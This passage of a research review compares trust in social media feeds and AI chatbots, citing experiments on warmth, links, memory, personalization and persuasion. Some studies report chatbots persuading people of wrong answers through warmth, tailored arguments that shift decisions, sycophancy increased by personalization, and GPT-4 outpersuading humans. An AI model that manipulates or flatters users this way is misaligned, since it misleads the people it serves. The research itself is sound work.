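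The X and Meta results are compatible. Turning ranking off did little in either experiment, and the Meta experiment could not show the effect of turning it on because Facebook and Instagram users already had ranked feeds. If ranking mainly affects whom people follow, a few months without it may not undo much. But the platforms differ in their users, formulas and owners, so a rightward shift on X in 2023 is poor evidence about Facebook.

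Ranking can also change what people write, as Milli and colleagues point out. If angry posts reach more readers, politicians and influencers have a reason to produce more of them, and people with chronological feeds will see those posts too. All these experiments miss this possible effect, because changing the feeds of a few thousand people doesn't stop everyone else from posting for the ranked feed.

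### From Cambridge Analytica to the courts

The order of posts was only one reason people had to doubt social media companies. In January 2018 Facebook announced that it would favour posts likely to start conversations, especially among friends and family. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, said he expected people to spend less time on the site as a result.

Two months later, Cambridge Analytica became a worldwide scandal. A personality quiz had harvested data from roughly 87 million Facebook profiles (Schuettler, 2026, *New Mexico jury finds Facebook liable for deceiving users about privacy protections*). Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm whose clients included Trump's 2016 campaign, bought the data to target advertisements. Facebook had failed to protect personal data, but the scandal had little to do with how it ranked posts.

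In 2021, The Wall Street Journal published the Facebook Files, a series based on internal documents leaked by Frances Haugen, a former employee. In the documents, Facebook researchers warned that the 2018 ranking change was rewarding outrage. According to *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay, 2026), the Journal also found that the company knew Instagram could harm the mental health of teenagers, especially girls. The leak probably damaged moral trust more than the ranking change had, because a company can choose a bad formula in good faith, but keeping quiet about known harm is harder to excuse.

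Juries began to rule on these matters only in 2026. On September 25, a New Mexico jury found 26 of 29 public statements by Facebook and its executives willfully deceptive, according to *Eight Years On, Cambridge Analytica Scandal Catches Up With Meta* (Hendrix, 2026). Nine of the 26 were about the company's response to Cambridge Analytica, and others were about its policies on hate speech, violence and misinformation.

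The jury counted nearly 44 million violations, using figures that roughly match the state's population and its number of Facebook users. The state wants the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, or about $219 billion in total. That is more than Meta's 2025 revenue, so the judge will probably set a much lower sum. Meta disputes the verdict. Schuettler reports that Meta's lawyers called the evidence outdated and said the state had found only one other data breach in five years of gathering material.

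Another group of cases concerns addictive design. The plaintiffs say companies built features to keep young people on their apps. A Los Angeles jury reached the first verdict in these cases on March 25, 2026. It found Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, liable for harm to a 20-year-old woman, and the companies were to pay $6 million. In June, a judge refused to overturn the verdict, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026). The companies appealed in July, according to NewsRadio WFLA's *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict* (2026).

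Meta has also lost a child-safety case in New Mexico, where a jury set a penalty of $375 million in March. In August a judge ordered the company to pay another $567 million into a fund for the state's young people.

Later that month Meta agreed to pay $17 billion, about 8% of its 2025 revenue, to settle claims by 47 states. It also agreed to add safety measures such as daily time limits for children. The deal ended a trial in which the states accused Meta of deliberately designing addictive features and hiding them from the public. Ortutay reports that Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director, testified that the company put profits ahead of safety. He said Meta focused on how often and how long people used its products, even when this harmed their mental well-being.

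Most of the other cases that came up for trial have been settled. In early November, Snap settled with two teenagers whose case was about to go before a Los Angeles jury, after Meta, TikTok and YouTube had done the same. The case is one of over 3,000 in a state proceeding, and a federal proceeding includes another 3,000 or more, according to *Social Media Addiction Cases Are Settling Before Trial. What Does It Mean?* (Bansal, 2026).

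Settlements are weak evidence that the designs caused harm. They are not admissions of liability, as the law professor Carolina Rossini told Bansal. Gregory Dickinson, who also teaches law, thinks the companies have a decent defence on causation, because a plaintiff can rarely show that a particular feature harmed her. He thinks they are settling even cases they might win because juries have little sympathy for them. If that is right, the settlements are partly a result of lost trust. The verdicts also came too late to explain low trust in earlier years.

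### Was trust in feeds ever high?

Surveys about news do not fit well with the idea that people trusted their feeds until ranking and scandal put them off. In the Reuters Institute's 2018 survey, carried out shortly before the Cambridge Analytica scandal broke, 23% of people trusted news on social media. In 2026 the figure was 22%. Trust in news overall fell from 44% to 37% over the same period. The 2018 survey covered fewer countries, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no sign of a collapse in trust in social media.

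People could still have lost trust in ways that a question about news would not measure. For example, they may have stopped believing that Facebook would protect their private messages, or changed their minds about the company's motives.

The main rival explanation is that people have come to trust institutions less in general. In the United States, confidence in Congress, newspapers and organized religion was falling long before Facebook opened in 2004. Someone who distrusts large organizations will probably distrust Meta too, however it ranks posts.

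Trust in social media for news fell less than trust in other institutions, so a general decline could explain the fall without any effect from ranking. But this comparison has two problems. Trust that starts at 23% has little room to fall, and social media may have contributed to the general decline. Gauthier and colleagues found that X's ranking demotes posts by traditional media and promotes conservative content. If feeds make people more suspicious of newspapers or governments, comparing trust in social media with trust in those institutions hides some of the feeds' influence.

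General distrust also doesn't explain why people trust some sources much less than others. Search engines have the same kind of owners and also make their money from advertising, yet people trust news from them considerably more than news on social media. Something particular to social media must explain the gap.

People may have lost trust in social media feeds because of how platforms rank posts, but also because anyone can post. Even a chronological feed would contain strangers' rumours and scams, and a careful reader would be right not to trust it very far. Survey questions about "news on social media" can't separate distrust of the people who post from distrust of how the platform selects their posts.

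The experiments do not show why people lost trust either, because Milli, Piccardi, Gauthier and their colleagues measured emotions, political attitudes and platform use rather than trust in the feed. The closest evidence is a survey by Rathje and colleagues, cited in Milli and colleagues' audit, in which American adults said that platforms amplify negative and hostile posts but should not. People who believe this have a reason to doubt that the platform serves their interests. But people can dislike a feed without distrusting it. Someone may hate the political posts on Facebook and still rely on it to find out which local roads are flooded.

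A platform could directly test whether feed ranking affects trust by giving randomly chosen users a chronological feed and asking everyone, some months later, how much they trust what they see. The test would have to run for a long time, because people may not notice that the order of their posts has changed. When Piccardi and colleagues asked participants whether the extension had affected their experience of X, about three-quarters, including people in the control groups, had noticed no effect.

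## How does the form of a conversation affect trust?

The same claim can reach someone as a post or as a reply. A feed might show a video of a stranger saying magnesium tablets cure insomnia, with 40,000 likes and an argument in the comments. An assistant might make the same claim in three polite sentences, seconds after a user mentions sleeping badly.

The same claim is no truer in a chatbot's reply than in a social media post, but the reply may seem more trustworthy. It reads as if a helpful person wrote it, and it answers a question the user asked. It also has no comments below it disputing the claim, and the user may think of a machine as more neutral than a stranger selling tablets.

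Researchers have tested all four differences, though mostly by comparing chatbots with search engines, encyclopedias or human experts rather than with feeds. In these experiments, a friendly manner and a chat format raise trust somewhat, and apparent competence raises it much more. Telling people that a text comes from AI does not seem to raise it.

### Treating a program like a person

In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, described ELIZA, a program that could imitate a psychotherapist. It mostly rephrased what people typed as questions. Weizenbaum later recalled that his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months, asked him to leave the room while she used it. The tendency to read understanding into a program's words is now called the ELIZA effect.

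In the 1990s Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass, communication researchers at Stanford University, argued that people apply social rules to computers without meaning to. In one experiment by Nass and colleagues, people rated a computer more highly when they answered questions about it on that same computer than when they answered them on a different one, apparently out of politeness.

*The Embodied Hijack* cites a systematic review which found that users attribute beliefs and intentions to systems even while acknowledging that the systems have none. They do so most consistently when a system uses language and responds to what they say. Chatbots do both in every exchange. The software that ranks a feed also responds to users, but without words, so they have little to anthropomorphize.

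People can be polite to a program without relying on it, so the effect on trust needs its own test. *AI talking science*, by Greussing, Hendriks and colleagues, describes the closest one, a German experiment from February 2024 in which 1,059 people read about nanoparticles in sunscreen. Some saw the information appear gradually as a chat, with typing indicators, while others saw equivalent content all at once under headings.

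People who watched the chat rated the source as more trustworthy and objective, and the information as more credible. The researchers had expected the chat to lower ratings of objectivity, because a humanlike exchange might stop people from thinking of the chatbot as an unbiased machine. They suggest a quick reply may seem more honest because it leaves less time to make something up, but they did not test this.

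The experiment also included a human scientist who answered questions online. The researchers found no clear sign that the chat format helped the chatbot more than the scientist, so the format may make any source more convincing. However, participants watched a chat rather than taking part in one.

Hearing an answer may have a similar effect to seeing it unfold. In a 2024 experiment by Michelle Cohn and colleagues with 2,165 Americans, people rated a system's answers as more accurate when they both heard and read them than when they only read them. Wording the answers with "I" instead of "the system" raised accuracy ratings in only one of the contexts tested.

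Making a chatbot more humanlike does not always make people trust it more. *Why do we Trust Chatbots?* (2026) argues that a visible face or eyes may make users feel less anonymous, and so less willing to confide in a chatbot or accept its guidance. On this view, text chat appeals to people partly because it feels like talking to someone without being watched.

### Warmth and competence

Psychologists have found that people judge one another largely on warmth (friendliness and good intentions) and competence. Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to chatbots in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions*. They instructed Google's Gemini 2.0 to show minimal, medium or maximal warmth and competence, in every combination. Fifty-eight people then talked with it about biology, American history, healthy living or relationships, and rated it on seven-point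 scales.

| Change in the chatbot | Change in rated human-likeness | Change in rated trust |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth, minimal to medium | +1.02 | +0.54 |
| Warmth, medium to maximal | Not significant | Not significant |
| Competence, minimal to medium | Not significant | +1.97 |
| Competence, medium to maximal | Not significant | +0.34 |

Warmth made the chatbot seem more human, while competence mainly increased people's trust in it. Going from minimal to maximal competence raised trust by 2.31 points, almost four times as much as the same change in warmth.

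But the researchers deliberately made the minimally competent chatbot bad, and few people would keep using a product like that. Most popular assistants are at least fairly competent. Among chatbots at that level, extra competence added 0.34 points of trust, while making a cold chatbot moderately warm added 0.54. Warmth could therefore matter more than the overall comparison suggests when people choose between two good assistants.

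Another 57 people talked with versions of the chatbot that varied in empathy. Trust rose by about half a point when the chatbot seemed to understand the user's feelings, but not when it seemed to share them. The participants in both groups were about 21 years old on average, and they rated their trust without having to risk anything on it.

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, tested warmth by giving 199 people six hard multiple-choice questions and showing them a chatbot's answer to each. Three of the answers were wrong. For example, the chatbot named a type of mosquito as the single man-eating animal that had killed the most people. The correct answer was a tigress from Champawat in India. Participants could look things up, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

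The researchers randomly gave each person a warm or a neutral chatbot. People agreed with the warm one more often when it was wrong. Warmth can therefore weaken calibrated trust, because it makes people rely more on an answer without improving it. Yazan and colleagues also cite an experiment by Takayanagi and colleagues in which people trusted an extroverted AI financial adviser more even though its guidance was worse.

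Whether people checked a chatbot's answers depended mostly on the person, including how much they already trusted chatbots. Some checked every time and others never did. Some people accepted wrong answers even when they could search the web.

### Seeming to have a mind

A chatbot can be warm without seeming to have feelings or consciousness. In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) examined whether people who attribute a mind to ChatGPT also follow its advice.

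In one study, 410 American adults rated ChatGPT's capacity for consciousness and for 20 mental states, such as planning, memory, fear and hope. They also answered 40 questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. After each answer, they saw advice that was supposedly from ChatGPT and could change their answers. The advice actually came from earlier participants and was right about 62% of the time.

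Most participants (57%) allowed some possibility that ChatGPT was conscious, though half of all participants gave it a score of 6 or less out of 100. When the advice contradicted them, people changed their answers 58% of the time. Their accuracy barely changed, from 62.7% of questions before the advice to 63.1% after it.

People who rated ChatGPT as more conscious were more likely to say that they trusted its advice in general (correlation 0.25), but they were not more likely to take its advice (correlation −0.10). People who thought it more intelligent did take its advice more.

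People's stated trust therefore differed from their behavior. This may be because a question about the population of Colombia calls only for performance trust. Seeing a mind in a chatbot might matter more to someone asking whether to leave a partner, which also calls for moral trust, but the experiment did not cover such advice. It also measured existing beliefs without changing them, so it cannot show that believing ChatGPT is intelligent causes people to follow its advice.

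The features that make a chatbot seem conscious seem to differ from those that lead users to trust its factual claims. *AI models as consciousness attributors* describes an earlier survey in which signs of self-reflection and emotion did more than apparent knowledge to make a chatbot seem conscious. If so, a company could make its assistant seem more conscious without making users more likely to trust what it says about facts.

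### Asking instead of scrolling

The agency users perceive in an assistant can conflict with their own sense of agency. If an assistant seems to have a mind and plans of its own, its user might feel less in control.

Feeds offer some control, since people choose whom to follow and what to skip, but an assistant's user can also ask for more detail.

People who get news from chatbots often direct the conversation by asking follow-up questions. In the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey, 42% of them did this, making it the most common use overall and in 33 of the 45 markets where the institute asked. Another 35% got the latest news and 34% got summaries, which were the most common use in Britain and Canada. Because few people use chatbots for news, the 42% amounts to roughly 4% of the public.

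Their reasons are mostly practical. The Reuters Institute found that 42% wanted more depth or explanation, 39% said chatbots were faster than other ways of getting news, and 35% liked feeling that they could get an answer to any question. Only 23% said they simply preferred interacting with a chatbot, so most seem to be drawn by what a conversation lets them do more than by the conversation itself.

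Experiments on forecasting suggest that people are also more willing to rely on a machine when they have some control over it. The psychologists Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found that people often reject an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even if it forecasts better than they do. In later experiments, published in 2018, people were much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts. Letting them make small changes worked about as well as letting them make larger ones.

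Users who ask an assistant to reconsider an answer have some control over what it produces, which could plausibly increase their trust in it. But if a little control is enough, a feed's "not interested" button should also increase trust. It may do so, or people may doubt that pressing it changes anything.

*Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* (Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg, 2026) suggests another way control could build trust. Someone who writes a prompt, judges the reply and refines the question may feel that they worked out the answer themselves. The researchers say this may be why some people who are sceptical of doctors think well of medical AI, but they did not test the idea. If they are right, control could make people less careful, because they would be less inclined to check a conclusion that felt like their own.

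Users have more control over the question than the answer, because the company decides how the model is trained, which instructions it gets and which sources it can search. A follow-up question may expose a mistake, but the reply comes from the same model and can repeat the error in different words. A third of people who use chatbots for news ask them to assess how reliable a news source is, so their trust in the chatbot can affect which other sources they trust.

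Asking a different AI system may work better. In the experiment with the six questions, people who consulted another AI source gave more accurate answers, while those who searched the web did not. Participants chose where to look, so the result may partly reflect differences between the people who chose each source.

### One answer instead of many voices

People on a social media feed disagree in public. Under a post about vaccines, a reader may find a nurse correcting a claim in the post, a stranger insulting the nurse, and the number of likes on each comment. An assistant usually condenses its material into a single reply in an even tone. The reply may mention that experts disagree, but the reader does not see their exchange.

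*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) provides the best evidence on how such details affect trust. In spring 2024, Li and Aral showed 4,927 American adults answers to nine questions on subjects such as gun control, inflation and vaccines. The text came from Google's AI Overviews, the AI summaries that appear above ordinary search results. They kept the text the same and varied what appeared around it. Participants rated how accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy each answer was, and the researchers averaged the ratings into one score from 1 to 7.

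| Change to the presentation | Change in trust |
|---|---|
| Adding links to sources | +0.09 |
| Replacing one valid link with a broken or irrelevant one | −0.02 (not significant) |
| Adding colour highlights that show how well other web pages support each statement | −0.16 |
| Highlighting only the doubtful statements, instead of doubtful and well-supported ones | −0.34 |
| Saying that few users found the AI's information helpful, instead of most | −0.21 |

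Showing doubt made people trust an answer less, even though the wording was the same. Trust was lower than for plain text even when green highlights marked supported statements and orange ones marked doubtful statements. This supports the idea that an assistant benefits from giving a smooth answer that leaves out disagreement. It also gives companies a reason not to show uncertainty, even where showing it would help users decide what to check.

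Links raised trust whether or not all of them were valid. Participants who got links spent about six seconds longer on each question, but they rated answers with a faulty link about the same as answers with only valid links. But the effect of links was small, and only one link in each faulty answer was broken or irrelevant, so a careful reader could have clicked on a valid one. Still, links seem to reassure people partly by being there. They suggest that other sources support the answer, and few people check whether that is true.

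Another experiment found no effect of popularity, although the figures for users who found the information helpful seem to show that it matters. In *AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception*, Hoq, Facciani and Weninger (2025) asked 1,000 people to rate the accuracy of 21 political headlines from 0 to 10. Each headline appeared with no likes, shares or comments, or with a low, medium or high number of them. These counts did not significantly affect how accurate people thought a headline was or whether they would share it.

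The two results are compatible because a like can mean that a post is funny or that it annoys the right people, whereas a report that only 15% of users found an answer helpful is a judgement of its quality. Hiding like counts therefore probably does little for trust in assistants, though hiding dissatisfied readers' opinions might do more. Hoq and colleagues also point out that the counts may have meant little to people outside a familiar platform.

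### When the interface makes no difference

Two experiments found that a chatbot's text had no special influence on people. In July 2023, Huschens, Briesch and colleagues showed 606 people short texts about the Academy Awards, Canada, malware and the US Senate (*Do You Trust ChatGPT?*, 2023). Each person saw the texts in a picture of ChatGPT's interface, in a picture of Wikipedia's or as plain text. Half of the texts came from Wikipedia, and ChatGPT wrote the other half.

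People found the texts about equally credible in all three interfaces. They also saw no difference in competence or trustworthiness between the human and AI texts, but they rated the AI texts as clearer and more engaging. Someone might therefore prefer to read ChatGPT without believing it any more than Wikipedia.

*Users do not trust recommendations from a large language model more* (2024) reports an experiment in which 199 Americans could win or lose small sums by following an AI assistant's answers. Some received answers from ChatGPT, and others received them from Google's featured snippets, which are passages that Google's software picks out of web pages. Participants trusted and relied on the two sources about equally. Learning that an answer had been wrong reduced trust by a similar amount in both groups.

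These results count against the idea that fluent AI prose or a familiar chat window is enough to gain people's trust. They are weaker evidence about conversation, because no participant in either experiment asked their own questions. In the second experiment, participants did not know which kind of AI had supplied the answers. An introduction to Canada also gives readers little to disagree about.

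### Do people think machines are objective?

Researchers use the term "machine heuristic" for a mental shortcut in which people assume that machines follow rules, have no feelings or interests, and are therefore less biased than humans. If people relied heavily on this shortcut, they would trust the same words more from a machine than from a person.

Li and Aral told some participants that AI had produced a text and told others that it had not. Trust was 0.04 points higher among people who thought the text was an ordinary search result, which is less than 1% of the scale's range. The difference was statistically significant in an initial test, but when the researchers repeatedly reshuffled the group labels at random, a gap at least that large appeared 27% of the time. The evidence for the study's main finding, that people trust AI search less than ordinary search, is therefore weak. People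 were also 0.14 points less willing to share the AI version with a friend, and this result passed the same check.

In Greussing and colleagues' experiment, people rated a human scientist's trustworthiness at 5.64 out of 7 and a chatbot's at 5.11. They also thought the scientist was more objective. The researchers had predicted the reverse.

Landrum and colleagues asked 1,502 American adults in July 2025 to judge health advice that supposedly came from a nurse, ChatGPT or an "AI nurse" trained on medical data. On a five-point scale, people rated the credibility of the nurse's advice at 3.53, ChatGPT's at 3.21 and the AI nurse's at 3.13. The content of the advice mattered about as much as its source, since advice that fitted common sense scored 3.46 and correct but surprising advice scored 3.12.

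One scenario was about freezing eggs to have children later, a subject on which people might suspect a nurse of having political or moral views. Participants did not see the AI's advice as less politically biased than the nurse's. But for each of the three sources, the most common view was that it had no political bias, so the machines had little room to be rated less biased than the nurse.

Machines might have more of an advantage where people already distrust the human source. The experiment on political headlines provides some evidence for this. Besides varying the number of likes, Hoq and colleagues showed some participants ChatGPT's verdict on each headline, ranging from accurate to inaccurate. Others saw labels from Ground News, which classifies news outlets by political bias. A third group saw those labels reversed, and a control group saw none.

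The Ground News labels raised average accuracy ratings slightly more than ChatGPT's verdicts did. The labels worked well when a headline matched the reader's politics but much less well when it didn't, and conservatives found them less persuasive than liberals and moderates did. The effects of ChatGPT's verdicts varied less across political groups.

The comparison is not entirely fair to either source. An "inaccurate" verdict lowers a headline's rating and an "accurate" one raises it, so strong effects can cancel out in the average. A bias label also gives different information from a verdict on accuracy, so people may have followed ChatGPT's verdicts because they answered the question being asked, not because they came from a machine.

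Landrum and colleagues found another sign that trust in a machine depends on what people think of the alternative. Participants who were more sceptical of medicine rated the AI nurse as more competent, with a correlation of 0.18, but they did not rate ChatGPT as more competent. Distrust of medicine therefore does not necessarily lead to trust in a chatbot.

People may therefore doubt that a chatbot is more objective than a scientist or a nurse, but still find it more objective than a political opponent or an anonymous account. None of these experiments tested the second comparison, which is closer to the choice between an assistant and a social media feed.

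### People who use both ChatGPT and Google

Experiments with prepared texts don't show what happens when people use a chatbot every day. *Personality over Precision* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2025) surveyed 173 Americans who had used both ChatGPT and Google to look for information. All of them used Google daily, and 113 also used ChatGPT daily, while the other 60 used it less often.

| Average agreement, from 1 to 5 | Daily users of both | Mainly Google users |
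|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT is trustworthy | 4.30 | 3.47 |
| Google is trustworthy | 4.17 | 4.00 |
| ChatGPT has a personality or human-like qualities | 3.97 | 3.03 |
| I would prefer ChatGPT because it is humanlike, despite incorrect or misleading information | 3.52 | 2.72 |

People who used both ChatGPT and Google daily trusted ChatGPT much more than people who mainly used Google did. But they trusted Google nearly as much, and when they had to choose, only 58% said they trusted ChatGPT more. Among mainly Google users, 83% picked Google.

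The people who trusted ChatGPT were often the ones who found it human-like, but the survey doesn't show whether that led them to trust it. Frequent use might lead people both to trust ChatGPT and to find it human-like, and the selection problem seen in the polls applies here too. Responses to the last statement in the table are also hard to interpret, because it is about accepting wrong information in general. Someone might agree while thinking of dinner recipes but feel very differently about medicines.

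The 2025 survey describes an earlier experiment by Xu and colleagues in which people who used ChatGPT trusted the answers more than people who used Google, even though ChatGPT did worse at checking facts. But Li and Aral found almost no difference in trust when the words were the same and only the label changed. The extra trust therefore probably comes from something that happens during use, such as being able to ask again, or from differences in the answers themselves.

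### A fair comparison with a feed

Few experiments, if any, have compared a chatbot with a social media feed carrying the same content. When people report in surveys that they trust chatbots more than feeds, the results cannot show whether they are responding to the conversation or to better information. To find out, researchers would have to separate features that usually occur together.

| Feature | One version | The other version |
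|---|---|---|
| Format | Replies in a chat | Posts in a feed |
| Control | The participant chooses what to see next | The software chooses |
| Voices | One voice | Several accounts, with likes and objections |
| Stated author | AI | People |

Combining these options gives 16 possible versions (2 × 2 × 2 × 2). Some would be unusual, such as a feed with a single author or a chat in which several people reply and disagree. These can be used to test, for example, whether a feed would seem more trustworthy if nobody argued in it.

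The researchers would write a large stock of short statements, half true and half false, on subjects such as medicines and tenants' rights. Participants with control would choose topics by asking the chatbot or searching the feed. Each participant without control would see the same statements in the same order as someone who had chosen them. Otherwise, people with control might trust the material more just because they had picked subjects they liked.

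To measure reliance, the researchers could pay people for accepting true statements and charge them for accepting false ones. They could then calculate how well people told the two apart:

discernment = share of true statements accepted − share of false statements accepted

Suppose, using invented numbers, that people accepted 80% of true statements and 60% of false ones from the chatbot, but 60% and 30% from the feed. They would rely on the chatbot more, yet their discernment, the difference between the two rates, would be 20 points for the chatbot and 30 for the feed. A survey would show their higher trust in the chatbot but would not measure how much worse they were at spotting its errors.

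The experiment would need to be large, because many of the effects found so far are small. An 80% chance of detecting a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation, at the usual 5% significance level, requires about 1,570 people on each side of a comparison, or roughly 3,140 in total. Every participant counts toward all four comparisons, so about 196 people for each of the 16 versions would be enough. Detecting whether two features strengthen each other would take more people.

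If the chat format, control or the single voice raised trust even when the statements were identical, part of chatbots' advantage would come from the conversation itself. If people trusted all 16 versions about equally, the advantage would more likely come from the content of the answers, including how accurate and flattering they are and how well they fit the user.

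## Does personalization make an assistant more trusted?

In experiments, personalization has had little or no effect on how much people say they trust an assistant, even though an answer that takes account of the user's job, health or family seems an obvious reason to trust it more than a feed. Personalization can make people more likely to change a decision, and it often makes the model more likely to agree with them. It also requires people to give a company details they might not tell a friend.

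### Choosing posts and adapting answers

Suppose a woman with a sore back watches two stretching videos to the end. The platform's software finds other people who did the same and moves the videos they liked higher in her feed. It doesn't need to detect that her back hurts, and the videos' creators know nothing about her.

An assistant can tailor its answers to what a user tells it. If a user asks for exercises and mentions that she is pregnant and sits at a desk all day, the assistant can leave out exercises that are unsafe in pregnancy and describe some she can do at work. If the company saves those details, she won't have to repeat them next month.

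*Synthetic gatekeeping in health chatbots* argues that a personalized answer with a suggested next step is harder to inspect than a ranked list. Someone who doubts one video in a feed can scroll to another, but she can't easily tell which sources or warnings are missing from an answer written only for her.

Some assistants also personalize their responses based on people's behavior, as feeds do. Google's Gemini can draw on a person's web search history, and the Meta AI app uses people's activity on Facebook and Instagram (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025, *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*). Users may never have thought of this activity as information they were giving an assistant.

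### How memory works

A company personalizes an assistant by storing text and later adding it to the prompt. Chatting does not immediately change the underlying model. The stored text can include instructions the user has written, short facts that software has picked out of earlier chats ("is vegetarian", "has a daughter starting school"), summaries of whole conversations, and data from connected accounts. The model uses all of this text as background to the question, so an outdated or mistaken entry can affect an answer as easily as a correct one.

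OpenAI introduced saved memories in ChatGPT in 2024. Users could read the list, delete single entries or turn the feature off. Deleting a chat did not delete the memories taken from it, so users had to delete both to remove a detail completely. Deleting a memory stops the assistant from using it, though the company may keep a copy for a time for security or legal reasons. In 2025 OpenAI also let ChatGPT draw on past chats more broadly. Users could turn this off, but had no full list of entries to check.

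Assistants' memory now covers more sensitive subjects. In June 2026 OpenAI began letting ChatGPT users connect their financial accounts and save "financial memories" (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026, *Annie, Are You Okay?*).

People can take some of this material with them when they change assistants. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built their own assistant for the field experiment on political persuasion in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They asked participants who already used AI to bring a "handoff document", written by their usual assistant, that described their preferences.

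### Who finds the information personal?

In the Pew Research Center survey on health information, 23% of people who get such information from chatbots call it highly personalized, compared with 11% of those who get it from social media. More people say it is not too or not at all personalized, 47% for chatbots and 59% for social media.

People gave social media a low rating for personalization, even though software selects the posts for each user. They probably take "personalized" to mean that the information deals with their own case, which a video made for thousands of viewers rarely does.

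Half of frequent users of chatbots for health information call the information highly personalized, against 17% of less frequent users. Frequent users are also much more likely to call it accurate. The survey asked everyone only once, so it can't show whether personalization builds trust, and other explanations fit just as well. People who trust a chatbot may tell it more about themselves, which allows it to tailor its answers more. Or keen users may rate everything about a product they like highly.

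Other results from the survey support the second explanation. People who often get health information from social media also rate its accuracy much higher than other users do, even though few people find it personalized. Among people who get health information from chatbots, 30% of those under 50 call it highly personalized, compared with 10% of those 50 and older, yet similar shares of both groups call it accurate.

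People can also like personalization without trusting the product more. In Yazan and colleagues' survey of people who use both ChatGPT and Google, personalized responses were the most common reason for preferring ChatGPT, even among those who mainly used Google. Most of that group trusted Google more.

### Five days of relationship advice

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, is the longest controlled test of personalization described here. The researchers randomly assigned people to one of three versions of a chatbot and had them talk to it about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One version had no information from earlier sessions, another received summaries of the previous days' conversations, and the third received a profile based on a long questionnaire about the person's life and personality. The analysis covers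 the 992 people who finished all five days.

Participants noticed the personalization, but it did not make them feel closer to the chatbot. Average closeness was 4.16 without personalization, 4.18 with memory and 4.22 with the questionnaire profile, differences too small to distinguish from chance. Closeness rose by about 0.15 points a day in all three groups. People also came to see the chatbot as more competent and useful, at about the same rate whether or not it had information about them.

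Repeated use therefore mattered more than personalization. Velez and colleagues saw a similar rise in their field experiment, where average trust in the assistant went from 3.27 to 3.42 out of 5 over four weeks. They had no comparison group for that change. They also paid people to complete tasks with the assistant, so the result may not apply to people who try a chatbot and give up.

After the first session of the DeepMind trial, people in both personalized groups were less inclined to take the chatbot's advice than the control group, by 0.35 to 0.41 standard deviations. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot that seems to know someone too soon can feel intrusive. But the memory group's chatbot had nothing to remember yet, and the researchers acknowledge that its instructions on how to personalize may have made its advice less appealing.

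The study measured closeness and competence, which are not quite the same as trust, and it lasted five days, whereas people use real assistants for months. The researchers also chose the topics. Memory might matter more to someone who returns to the same illness or lawsuit every week and would otherwise have to explain it again.

### Changing decisions without gaining trust

Rahman and colleagues measured performance trust and moral trust directly. They asked 240 American investors to rank three anonymized pharmaceutical companies as long-term investments. Each person then discussed the choice with an AI that argued for either the same ranking or a different one, and ranked the companies again. For half the participants, the AI tailored its arguments to their age, income, household, occupation and values. It might tell one person that they would rather own something lasting than chase a quick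 profit.

| Outcome | Without tailored arguments | With tailored arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their ranking | 35.0% | 59.2% |
| Performance trust (0 to 7) | 5.25 | 5.41 |
| Moral trust (0 to 7) | 4.98 | 5.05 |
| Felt influenced by the AI (1 to 7) | 4.46 | 5.20 |

Tailored arguments made people much more likely to change their rankings, and moved those rankings closer to the AI's. Neither kind of trust changed significantly, although the experiment was too small to rule out a modest effect. Matching the AI's style of speech to the user's personality had no clear effect on decisions or trust.

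The researchers had assigned the AI's ranking in advance, without regard to the participant. The AI could therefore tell a retired teacher and a young engineer that the same ranking suited them, for different reasons. Personalized arguments can make advice seem chosen for a person when only the explanation was tailored to them. A user who sees her salary and plans in an answer has good reason to check whether the recommendation would change if her circumstances were different.

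The result has limits. Tailoring did not change how much more likely people said they were to invest in the AI's top choice than in its bottom one. Participants were not investing their own money, and all three companies were defensible choices, so changing the order had no consequences for them.

In another experiment, tailoring an AI assistant's explanations to the user made it less persuasive. Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, told 407 people in Britain about an imaginary city planning flood barriers. Experts recommended setting money aside for risks, and an assistant then argued that the experts had exaggerated the danger. For some participants, it explained its points with analogies from their job, studies or hobbies.

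When the assistant had a neutral tone, tailored analogies reduced its effect on people's confidence in the experts by about 7 points on a 100-point scale. A warm, tailored version affected confidence about as much as the neutral, untailored one. Tailoring had no significant effect on trust or on final decisions. In every version, more than half of the people who had approved the experts' budget rejected it after the chat.

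The two experiments probably had different results because they used personal details for different purposes. A person's income and plans are relevant to an investment, but a love of gardening is irrelevant to a flood budget. Yazan and colleagues suggest that the analogies may have diluted the arguments or made people suspect that the assistant was trying to persuade them.

### How much does tailoring add to persuasion?

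Political experiments are the largest tests of whether personal information gives a chatbot more influence. They measure persuasion, which differs from trust because people can accept a good argument from a source they dislike.

The most widely quoted figure comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), in which 900 people debated GPT-4 or another person for ten minutes on subjects such as school uniforms. Some opponents received the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. The odds that people came to agree more with their opponent were 81.2% higher with a personalized GPT-4 than with a human who had no such information. This means that when the two were not equally persuasive, the personalized GPT-4 was more persuasive 64.4% of the time.

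That comparison changes two things at once, because the opponent is both an AI and has personal information. To isolate tailoring, GPT-4 with the information has to be compared with GPT-4 without it. The plain version had odds 21.9% higher than a human's, so tailoring accounts for the rest:

1.812 ÷ 1.219 ≈ 1.49, or odds about 49% higher

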